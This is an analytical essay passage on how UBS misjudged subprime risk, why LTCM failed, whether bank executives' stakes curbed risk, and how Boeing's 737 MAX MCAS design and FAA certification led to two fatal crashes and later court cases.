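UBS could make money on the tranches because it borrowed cheaply. The parent bank had an excellent credit rating and lent to all its businesses on the same favourable terms, however risky their investments were. If the tranches earned 0.2% a year more than UBS paid to borrow, $50bn of them would make $100m a year. At that rate, UBS would need 217 years to earn back what it lost.

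Until August 2007, UBS's senior managers did not know how much the bank had invested in subprime mortgages. Because the super senior tranches had AAA ratings, the bank's risk staff treated them as adding nothing to VaR and left them out of important internal reports. Managers also saw figures that excluded any investment the bank considered hedged, even if the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. The bank ran stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis, but had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

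UBS made a similar mistake with its emergency reserve. Varma points out in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* that the bank's treasury invested some of this reserve in American asset-backed securities from about 2002, after its credit staff had downgraded Japan. The traders assumed they could sell these securities within a month at a reasonable price. When the crisis came they could not, and UBS wrote down almost $2bn of the reserve.

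UBS had some warning. A few competitors began to cut back in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's own analysts gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", although they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. When Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment business UBS had set up, lost money on mortgages, the bank's internal auditors told a risk committee how quickly losses could wear away a CDO's lower tranches. The committee asked for a close examination of the investment bank, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. In May 2007, managers of the business that held the CDOs were still drafting growth plans that would require much higher VaR limits.

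The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn higher bonuses, or that risk staff had recognised the danger and ignored it. Most seem to have believed the securities were safe. These findings deserve some caution because the Commission relied partly on UBS's own inquiry, which did not try to establish individual responsibility. The Commission was also UBS's supervisor, and it acknowledged that supervisors had missed the danger too.

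UBS was harder on itself about pay. Swissinfo's *UBS report details bank's failings* says the bank blamed a culture of maximising revenue, excessive reliance on ratings and an unbalanced pay system. Lanka Business Online quotes UBS's admission that its pay gave staff "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term." The bank also judged its reliance on VaR "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. These admissions are compatible with the Commission's findings, because employees who sincerely trust an AAA rating may still have little reason to spend months checking it, especially if what they found could end a profitable business.

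The people in charge of UBS did not bear consequences in proportion to the bank's losses. The chairman, Marcel Ospel, stepped down in April 2008, when UBS's write-downs were already the largest that any bank had reported, according to Associated Press' *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008). Some of the managers responsible left with large severance payments, which the Commission called "irritating" but UBS was contractually obliged to make. In 2010, UBS told shareholders that its board had decided not to take former managers to court. Private Banker International reports that the write-downs since the third quarter of 2007 had by then passed 50bn Swiss francs.

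### The claim of bad luck

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that one of its main hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since January. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, blamed market moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. A standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from their average.

Goldman claimed to have seen 25-sigma losses on several days. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such losses would occur if daily results followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which large deviations are extremely rare. A loss of two sigma or more would happen on one trading day in 44, a three-sigma loss about once in three years, and a five-sigma loss once in nearly 14,000 years. A 25-sigma loss would happen once in a number of years with 136 digits, far longer than the 100,000 years one commentator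 had given. Dowd and colleagues compared its likelihood to that of winning Britain's national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

The calculation shows that the bell curve was the wrong model, but not that 25-sigma losses are almost impossible. Defenders of the banks could argue that real markets have "fat tails", meaning that extreme losses are far more common than the bell curve implies. Under one fat-tailed distribution that statisticians often use for markets, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, a 25-sigma loss happens about once in 300 years. Bad days also tend to come in groups, which makes several in a row less surprising. Dowd and colleagues dismissed fat tails too quickly when they argued that a 25-sigma loss would remain practically impossible even if it were 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely.

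Traders had offered the same excuse nine years earlier, when losses destroyed Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that at least two of the partners called the 1998 losses a "10 sigma" event, and that he heard two such statements himself.

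Taleb replies with what he calls Wittgenstein's ruler. If you measure a table with a ruler you do not trust, the result may tell you more about the ruler than the table. Let *B* be the hypothesis that the bell curve is right, *F* the hypothesis that a fat-tailed distribution is right, and *E* a 10-sigma loss. If these are the only two possibilities, Bayes' rule gives

*P(F | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | F) / P(E | B)] × [P(F) / P(B)]*

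On any given day, a 10-sigma loss has a chance of about 1 in 10²³ under the bell curve, but about 1 in 4,800 under the fat-tailed distribution above. Even someone who began a billion to one in favour of the bell curve should be more than 20 billion to one against it after a single such loss. A partner who calls a loss a 10-sigma event is therefore giving strong evidence that his model is wrong.

### People with their own money at stake

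LTCM is a good test of whether the risk of personal losses prevents this kind of error. The fund looked for pairs of very similar bonds whose prices had drifted apart, and bet that the gap would close. The gaps were tiny, so it borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own. It spread its bets across many countries and markets, expecting few to lose money at the same time. When Russia defaulted in August 1998, frightened investors around the world sold riskier bonds and bought safer ones. Gaps widened almost everywhere, so bets that had seemed unrelated lost money together.

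The fund lost about $4.6bn in 1998, including roughly $1.9bn of the partners' own money. The partners had returned $2.7bn to outside investors at the end of 1997 but left their own money in, so they clearly did not expect a disaster. The people who chose the trades had very strong reason to check their models and were among the best-qualified people in the world to do it.

Bank executives had large stakes too. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) examined whether those stakes had protected the banks. They calculated the value of the shares and options that the chief executives of 95 American banks and other lenders held in their own companies at the end of 2006. The median was $35.6m, more than eight times median annual pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had more than $1bn, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers more than $900m. Fahlenbrach and Stulz then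 compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences in size, earlier returns and other characteristics.

Banks whose chief executives had more to lose did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if personal exposure had prevented the error. The main measure of exposure was how many dollars an executive would gain if his bank's shares rose by 1%. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) 10.5 points lower. Large cash bonuses and share options, which critics had blamed for encouraging risk, showed no clear connection with performance after controlling for other differences between banks.

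The results do not show that large shareholdings cause bad decisions. Executives' stakes may have been large because their banks had taken profitable risks for years. The percentage of a bank that an executive owned also had no significant connection with the bank's share returns. Owning shares does not necessarily encourage caution, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. An executive whose interests match theirs may therefore accept more risk than is good for lenders and taxpayers.

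Fahlenbrach and Stulz also checked whether executives had avoided losses by selling or hedging their shares. More than three-quarters reported no sales during the crisis, and the researchers found no record of any hedging. Chief executives lost an average of $31.5m on their shares, although the median loss was about $5m. They concluded that the executives had taken risks they thought were good for shareholders and had not seen the crisis coming.

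### What executives had already cashed out

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected to drawing conclusions from executives' losses in 2008, because an executive who lost $900m that year may have made hundreds of millions from the same strategy before then. They added up what the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman received from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, in 2009 dollars.

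| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327m | $164m |
| Proceeds from shares and options | $1,106m | $850m |
| Value left after the collapse | $29m | $0 |
| Total | $1,462m | $1,014m |
| Value of their holdings at the start | $798m | $601m |
| Net gain | $664m | $413m |

Shareholders who held their shares throughout lost most of their money, but the executives of both banks finished well ahead. Neither bank took back any bonuses when the profits that had justified them disappeared. Executives generally had to wait five years before selling shares they received as pay, but most had been there so long that they could sell another batch every year. This gave them a reason every year to want a high share price right away, even if the bank ran a greater risk of collapsing later. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the claim that such pay caused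 the excessive risk-taking the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis".

Bebchuk and colleagues agree with the other side that the executives did not foresee the collapse, because they could have sold many more shares in 2007 if they had. They also say that they have shown a bad incentive, not that it affected anyone's decisions. Their estimate of the executives' net gain includes pay that the executives might have received under a safer strategy, so it does not measure what the executives earned by taking excessive risks. Their study covers two failed banks and does not compare them with banks that survived.

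Short-term pay and a wrong risk estimate can also combine to encourage excessive risk. Suppose an executive has $900m in shares, and a risky strategy would let him take out an extra $70m before any crash but add ten percentage points to the chance of losing the shares. If he knows this, his expected loss is $90m, and he should reject the strategy. If he relies on a risk model that estimates one point, he expects to lose only $9m, and the strategy looks very profitable. The early payment gives him a reason to take the risk, and the model's error keeps the possible loss of his shares from deterring him. Requiring him to keep his shares until retirement would reduce the temptation, but he might still choose the strategy if he thought it would make those shares more valuable.

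### The expectation of a rescue

A bank may also take risks because it expects the government to rescue it. This expectation increases risk-taking mainly by changing how lenders behave. If they think the state will repay them, they charge the bank less interest and watch less closely what it does with the money. The bank can then borrow more, and its shareholders keep the extra profit in good years.

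Investors appear to have valued this protection long before 2008. In September 1984 an American bank regulator told Congress that some banks were too big to fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw (1990) found that, after adjusting for market movements, shares in the banks investors thought he meant rose on the news, while those of other banks fell. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also cite Crawford, Ezzell and Miles (1995), who found that after the United States relaxed its banking rules, the link between chief executives' pay and performance strengthened most at banks with less capital. Crawford and colleagues interpreted this as a response to government deposit insurance that did not charge banks properly for their risks.

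It is harder to show that expected rescues explain the mortgage losses. Of the 98 companies Fahlenbrach and Stulz began with, 54 received government money in late 2008. The connection between executives' stakes and performance was no different at those companies than at the others. But this is a weak test, because a bank that received help in 2008 may not have counted on it in 2006.

A rescue also did little for a bank's shareholders. The Federal Reserve protected Bear Stearns' lenders in March 2008 by helping JPMorgan buy the bank, but Cayne sold his shares for $61m, down from a peak of $963m. Lehman was not rescued and went bankrupt that September. An executive who foresaw such losses would have sold his shares beforehand, whatever he expected the government to do for lenders. Expectations of a rescue may help explain how banks could borrow so much at such low rates, but not why their leaders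 kept so much of their own wealth in bank shares.

The evidence best supports the explanation that people sincerely believed models that were wrong. LTCM's partners and most bank executives left their own money where the models implied it was safe, and UBS was preparing to expand just before its losses began. Short-term pay probably made executives less inclined to question the models. Some lenders and traders knowingly sold bad mortgages, but they could pass the losses on to others, so their conduct is not evidence about firms that expected to bear the losses themselves.

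The banks would not have to pay for all the harm. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009, and people who lost their jobs in the recession had no practical way to make the banks compensate them. But the banks' own losses were large enough to justify far more care. UBS could have hired a large team to examine its $50bn of super senior tranches for a tiny fraction of the $21.7bn it lost on them.

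The trade ended when house prices fell, borrowers began to default and investors stopped buying the securities. Governments then had to keep the banks' losses from destroying the rest of the financial system. LTCM's collapse had been easier to contain. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks in September 1998, and they put in about $3.6bn of their own money. In 2008 the banks themselves needed help. That October, Switzerland provided UBS with 6bn francs of new capital, and the Swiss central bank agreed to take over up to $60bn of UBS's troubled assets.

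Regulators had not provided an independent check, because they relied on the same tools as the banks. International rules let large banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. UBS's top-rated tranches barely affected its VaR, so the rules required very little capital for them. The Basel Committee, which sets these rules, has since replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Expected shortfall would distinguish Portfolio A from Portfolio B only if the bank had already realised that a $2bn loss was possible. Capital protects a bank even against losses it has not foreseen, and among the ordinary banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's study, those with more capital at the end of 2006 came through the crisis better.

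## The Boeing 737 MAX

Bank supervisors had largely let banks measure their own risks. Aircraft makers face a stricter check, because a regulator has to approve each design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and by 2017 flying was safer than it had ever been. Then two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit the ground on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. On both flights, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

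The most detailed public account of the aircraft's design is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft. They judged Boeing and the FAA harshly. The Indonesian accident investigators and the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions about the software and how little the FAA understood about it.

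### New engines on an old aircraft

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival, Airbus, announced the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that would burn up to 15% less fuel. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees the next month that he doubted Boeing would put new engines on its own 737. He preferred to design a new small aircraft. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, an updated 737 with new engines. Updating the 737 would be quicker than designing a new aircraft, and an industry analyst estimated that it would cost about $3bn instead of $10bn.

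The MAX became Boeing's fastest-selling aircraft. Airlines had ordered more than 3,600 by the time the FAA certified it in March 2017. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made a profit of $12m to $15m on each one, so those orders would earn it roughly $43bn to $54bn.

The 737 dates from the 1960s, when ground crews often loaded luggage by hand, so it sits close to the ground. The engines on the previous version cleared the runway by only 17 inches. The MAX's engines were too large to fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing lift, and the aircraft starts to fall.

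The engines' new position tended to make the nose rise further when it was already high. In one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back. FAA rules require the column's resistance to change smoothly. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS automatically pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

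### How MCAS became dangerous

The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed, and only when the aircraft had a high angle of attack and was under unusually strong acceleration, which airline passengers almost never experience. In March 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed and has to move further, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. Boeing also dropped the acceleration condition at low speed, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone could now trigger MCAS in an ordinary climb after take-off.

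Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing accepted this because it expected pilots to correct any malfunction. A stabiliser moving by itself was a familiar emergency on the 737, and pilots could stop it by using two switches to cut power to its motor. If they could do this in time, a false activation would not be catastrophic, and Boeing did not have to treat MCAS as critical to safety. The safety of the design therefore depended on how quickly pilots would recognise the malfunction.

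FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS in about four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing recorded this result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the documents also gave about four seconds as the typical reaction time, so Boeing could regard the slow response as an exception. But a design that relies on pilots has to allow for slow ones. The test had also involved a weaker version of MCAS, and the House committee found that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after making the system stronger.

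Boeing's own employees asked about the relevant risks. In December 2015 one of them asked whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down at once. After a test flight that month, an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. The engineer was told that they probably weren't, although a pilot fighting the system might gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position. In both crashes, the stabiliser did end up far out of position as the pilots fought the system.

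Boeing had already fitted a safer version of MCAS to a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to lower the nose. The tanker's pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls. This is strong evidence that people at Boeing could have foreseen the need for such safeguards. The MAX already carried a second sensor, so connecting MCAS to both would not have required new equipment.

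### The aim of avoiding simulator training

Airlines wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX with little extra training. The FAA grades the training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from A to E. Level A may mean only reading a bulletin, while level E requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing aimed for level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, called this a "design objective". In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided on the training level, Boeing announced that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator.

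Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, its first American customer for the MAX, a price cut of at least $1m per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200m and almost $400m. Requiring simulator training would also have made the MAX less attractive to other airlines, whose pilots could otherwise fly it almost immediately.

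This goal affected the design and how Boeing described it. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a second, computer-based measure of airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. The same year, employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They noted in the minutes that if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." They agreed to call it MCAS inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system.

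In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Senior managers had approved the stronger version of MCAS about three hours earlier. The FAA official who agreed to the request did not know about the change, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner did. The FAA eventually approved computer training that took about two hours. When some foreign airlines still wanted simulator training, Forkner argued against it, and he later told a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$."

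Boeing explained that a manual should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, without burdening them with details of every system. This is a reasonable principle, and Boeing believed that pilots could deal with a false activation without knowing its cause. The Indonesian investigators disagreed, pointing out that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than Speed Trim did and that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim. The 2013 minutes also show that Boeing's employees considered cost when they chose how to describe the system.

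### What the FAA did not know

The FAA had far too few staff to check a whole airliner, so it relied on delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of its design. Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. By November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also by Democratic staff, 25 FAA engineers and project managers oversaw about 1,500 Boeing engineers acting on the agency's behalf, or about 60 each.

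Delegation has an advantage, because a manufacturer's engineers usually understand its aircraft better than anyone at the regulator. But it works only if they can speak freely and pass on what they learn. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four of Boeing's representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing replied that no rule required it to share the result.

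The FAA had planned to approve the two safety analyses most relevant to MCAS, but in the last months before certification it passed final approval to Boeing. FAA staff wrote 88 papers on matters that needed special attention in the MAX, none of them about MCAS. An international panel of aviation regulators later found that separate groups had received only fragments of information about MCAS, so nobody at the agency saw how the whole system worked. The inspector general similarly reported that Boeing told the FAA early on that MCAS was a modification of Speed Trim that would act only in limited conditions, and that the agency did not examine it closely.

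Boeing maintains that it did not hide MCAS. Its lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA by name and described it as new, and that FAA staff had watched the stronger version working during test flights. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS's existence, but important documents still described the weaker version. The FAA's draft review in February 2019 found gaps in what Boeing had explained but no breach of the rules. If that is right, an aircraft with this flaw could pass certification without anyone breaking a regulation.

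Some of the FAA's weaknesses were of its own making. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft staff survey in 2020, 49% of those who replied did not expect the agency to act on safety concerns. The FAA had the power to refuse approval, but it depended on Boeing for much of its information and had become too willing to accept what Boeing told it.

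### The airlines' part in the crashes

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Bali fitted the aircraft with a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor that a Florida company had repaired. The sensor gave false readings, and the photographs he supplied as proof of the repair showed a different aircraft. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to use the cut-out switches, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not the stabiliser's movement or the use of the switches. The following morning's crew, who did not know that the switches had worked, fought MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

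William Langewiesche, a journalist and former pilot, argued in 2019 that better airmen would have survived. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's design, the sensor's faulty calibration, the incomplete log and the crew's handling of the emergency. In the Ethiopian crash, the first officer had only 207 hours on the 737, and the captain had not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. American investigators later complained that their Ethiopian counterparts had paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

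These criticisms are fair, but Boeing still bears responsibility. The two captains and Lion Air's first officer had each flown the 737 for more than 4,000 hours. The Ethiopian crew did cut power to the stabiliser, but by then they were flying so fast that they could hardly move it by hand. A company that sells aircraft around the world knows that some mechanics will make mistakes and some crews will react slowly. Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, told Congress that designers should not set traps and expect pilots to overcome them.

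An alert that the MAX's two sensors disagreed might have helped both crews. The aircraft was supposed to give one, but a software error had disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. It told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash, and it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as though it worked. Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety, and the FAA agreed that the rules did not require one. But the FAA pointed out that once the alert was part of the approved design, every MAX Boeing built had to have a working one.

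### Between the crashes

Before October 2018, Boeing's managers could sincerely have believed that MCAS was safe. After a crash that month killed 189 people, they had flight data showing what the software had done. If fear of losses makes companies correct dangerous products, it should have made Boeing correct MCAS then.

Boeing began work on new software within weeks. But its bulletin to pilots on 6 November described the symptoms of the failure and the cut-out procedure without mentioning MCAS. The FAA's emergency directive the next day also left it out, although an earlier draft had included it. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked for more information. In late January 2019 it told the FAA that its reasons for keeping MCAS out of the manual were still valid, and proposed the lowest level of training, in which pilots would only read about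 the system. The FAA replied on 1 March, nine days before Flight 302 crashed, that this might not be enough.

In December 2018 the FAA calculated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause another 15 fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet and kill more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. Officials thought the directive would help pilots cope in the meantime, and repeatedly said they lacked the data to justify grounding the fleet.

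The estimate is less damning than it sounds, because it covered decades of flying by thousands of aircraft. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, fifteen crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 aircraft were in service, on average, during the 133 days between the two crashes, which is about 110 aircraft-years. On these figures, the chance of a second crash in that time was only about 1%.

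The MAX's short record suggested a much higher risk. Airlines had about 250 of the aircraft by the time of the Lion Air crash. If deliveries had risen steadily over the previous 17 months, the fleet had had one fatal crash in about 180 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of another within 133 days was about 46%. A single crash is poor evidence of a long-run rate, and the warning to pilots should have reduced the danger. But the lower figure was also open to doubt. According to Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, the FAA's estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. By then, one of the two crews that had faced the failure had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot's help.

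Whether grounding the fleet was worth the money could depend on which of these figures we use. The eventual grounding cost Boeing, its suppliers and the airlines about $4bn a quarter, so 133 days would have cost almost $6bn. The second crash cost Boeing most of $20bn. Grounding the fleet would have saved an expected $200m if the chance of that loss was 1%, and about $9bn if it was 46%. The break-even point is about 30%, or somewhat lower if we also count the victims' lives.

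Even someone who believed the lower figure could have taken cheaper precautions. Boeing could have explained MCAS clearly in its first bulletin, told airlines exactly how the Lion Air crew had lost control, and recommended a simulator session. The first two would have cost almost nothing. Recommending simulator training would have cost more and meant admitting that one of the aircraft's main selling points was a mistake. Boeing did not recommend it until January 2020.

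Investors put little pressure on Boeing between the two crashes, and its share price was higher on 1 March 2019 than just before the first. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. China, the European Union and Canada banned it within three days, and the FAA followed on 13 March after tracking data showed similarities between the two flights. Boeing recommended a worldwide suspension the same day, although its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had reportedly called President Trump the day before to argue that the MAX was safe.

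### How good a gamble it was

By November 2020, when the FAA let the MAX return to service, Boeing's direct costs had reached about $20bn. Analysts estimated that it had also lost more than $60bn in sales, though it might recover some of them. If Boeing hoped to save *S* by avoiding simulator training, and a disaster like this would cost it *L*, avoiding the training made financial sense only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than *S/L*.

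| What Boeing would save | Saving | Highest added chance at which the gamble pays, for a $20bn loss | The same, for an $80bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest's price cut, firm orders only | $200m | 1% | 0.25% |
| Southwest's price cut, including options | $400m | 2% | 0.5% |
| One analyst's later estimate of Boeing's total cost for simulator training | $5bn | 25% | 6% |

The table assumes that proper training would have prevented the disaster. If training would have worked only half the time, the gamble would have been worth taking at twice these chances of disaster. The FAA's estimate of 15 further crashes still makes at least one almost certain over the life of the fleet. Boeing was therefore taking a terrible risk to save $400m, and a poor one even to save $5bn. Taking such a risk to save the cost of connecting a second sensor would also have been foolish.

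Boeing's financial exposure was also large compared with the harm. The 346 deaths amount to about $3.8bn if each is valued at about $11m, close to the figure American transport officials used at the time. Boeing's direct costs were five times as much. Merck, by contrast, probably paid for only a fraction of the harm Vioxx did. The usual remedy of making the producer pay more would have added little to Boeing's incentives.

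But most of Boeing's loss came from the grounding, which left it with hundreds of aircraft it could not deliver and airlines demanding compensation for the ones they could not fly. If regulators had let the MAX keep flying and Boeing had only had to compensate victims' families, at an average of $5m per victim, it would have lost about $1.7bn. The gamble to save $400m would then have been profitable if it raised the chance of the crashes by less than about 23 percentage points. Customers might have added to the loss by cancelling orders, but Boeing's strong incentive to avoid a crash came largely from regulators' power to ground its aircraft.

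### Who knew and who decided

People at Boeing knew different parts of the danger. Some engineers knew that MCAS used one sensor, some had seen it activate repeatedly, and others knew about the ten-second test. Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved the stronger version of MCAS. Teal told the House committee that he had known none of this. He had relied on the engineers' advice, but they did not report to him. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said. This resembles the case of General Motors' ignition switch, where no one person had all the facts that together revealed the danger.

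The people who made these decisions had reasons to keep the programme on schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing gave Teal restricted stock after the MAX's first flight in 2016, partly for keeping to the schedule, and gave Forkner's team an award for its work on the training requirements. An employee who insisted on more tests could therefore expect to delay a project on which his colleagues' success depended, while nobody would see an accident that the tests had prevented. This doesn't show that anyone knowingly traded lives for money.

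The consequences for individuals at Boeing were small. Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud in 2021, and his lawyers argued that engineers had not told him about the stronger version of MCAS. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Muilenburg lost his job in December 2019 but left with pay and benefits worth about $62m. He later paid $1m, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors after the crashes.

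After the Lion Air crash, senior managers could no longer claim not to have been told about MCAS. They may still have believed that following the bulletin would keep crews safe. In December 2018, Boeing admitted to the FAA that it had not tested in a simulator how pilots would cope with the combination of failures that could trigger MCAS. It had good reason to run such tests with ordinary airline crews immediately, and bad results would have strengthened the case for grounding its best-selling aircraft.

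### The court cases and the door plug

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA. The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid about $2.5bn and complied with anti-fraud laws for three years. Airlines were to receive $1.77bn of this and victims' families $500m. The criminal penalty was $243.6m, less than Boeing could have owed Southwest for simulator training. As with Massengill's elixir, the charge concerned what the company had said about its product, and the deaths were not part of the offence.

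On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement ended, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an unused emergency exit. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and that nobody had recorded the work. Ed Pierson, a manager at the same factory, had warned in June 2018 that pressure to build aircraft quickly was endangering safety. The door plug failure was a manufacturing fault and was not caused by the design fault in MCAS, but it suggests that a $20bn loss had not made Boeing reliably careful even five years later.

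The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks and limited how many Boeing could build. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and in July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty. The Center for AI Policy cited this plea in its argument for regulating AI, but the plea never took effect because Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December.

WTOP, a Washington news station, reports that in May 2025 the Justice Department offered to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1bn in fines, compensation and safety measures. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November. He did not agree that the deal served the public interest, but said the law did not let him block it for that reason. Some families appealed because they thought prosecutors had failed to consult them properly. The Fifth Circuit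 court of appeals unanimously ruled against them in March 2026, so Boeing has no criminal conviction over the MAX. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families had supported the deal and that the company deeply regretted the crashes.

Families have had more success in civil courts. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021 and has settled most of the claims. Its early settlements over the Lion Air crash were reportedly worth about $1.2m each. In the first civil trial to reach a verdict, in November 2025, a Chicago jury awarded more than $28m to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant who died in the Ethiopian crash. The difference suggests that a company can save a lot by settling early, especially with families who may struggle to sue in an American court.

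Airlines cancelled hundreds of orders for the MAX during the grounding, but most customers stayed. They had few alternatives, since Airbus was the only other large maker of such aircraft and already had more than 7,000 unfilled orders for its A320neo family in 2020. Boeing delivered about 600 airliners in 2025, its highest total since 2018, and won more net orders than Airbus. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing's own employees resume issuing safety certificates for some new MAX aircraft, a power the agency had taken away after the crashes.

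## How often producers' incentives do work

A defender of producers' incentives can object that Vioxx, UBS's mortgage securities and the 737 MAX show that incentives sometimes fail, but not how often. These cases are famous because they went wrong, and few people hear about a painkiller that a company drops after an early trial or a second sensor that an engineer adds before an aircraft first flies.

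This objection is correct. Suppose companies develop 1,000 products with a flaw that could kill many people. Ten disasters follow if they find and fix 99% of the flaws, and 500 follow if they fix only half. An author looking for half a dozen cases will find them either way. To learn which figure is closer to the truth, we need to count all the products, including the safe ones, or compare firms with different incentives.

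A list of known disasters also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, such as a drug that slightly raises the risk of a common disease. The list could therefore make producers look worse or better than they are.

Karen Lasser and colleagues (2002) followed 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. Companies withdrew 16 of them (2.9%) for safety reasons, and 45 received the FDA's strongest type of warning after they went on sale. About nine in ten had neither problem. But many of the drugs were still new, and Lasser's team estimated that one in five would be withdrawn or receive such a warning within 25 years. These figures also reflect the FDA's screening, since the agency had already rejected drugs it considered unsafe.

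### Aviation's safety record

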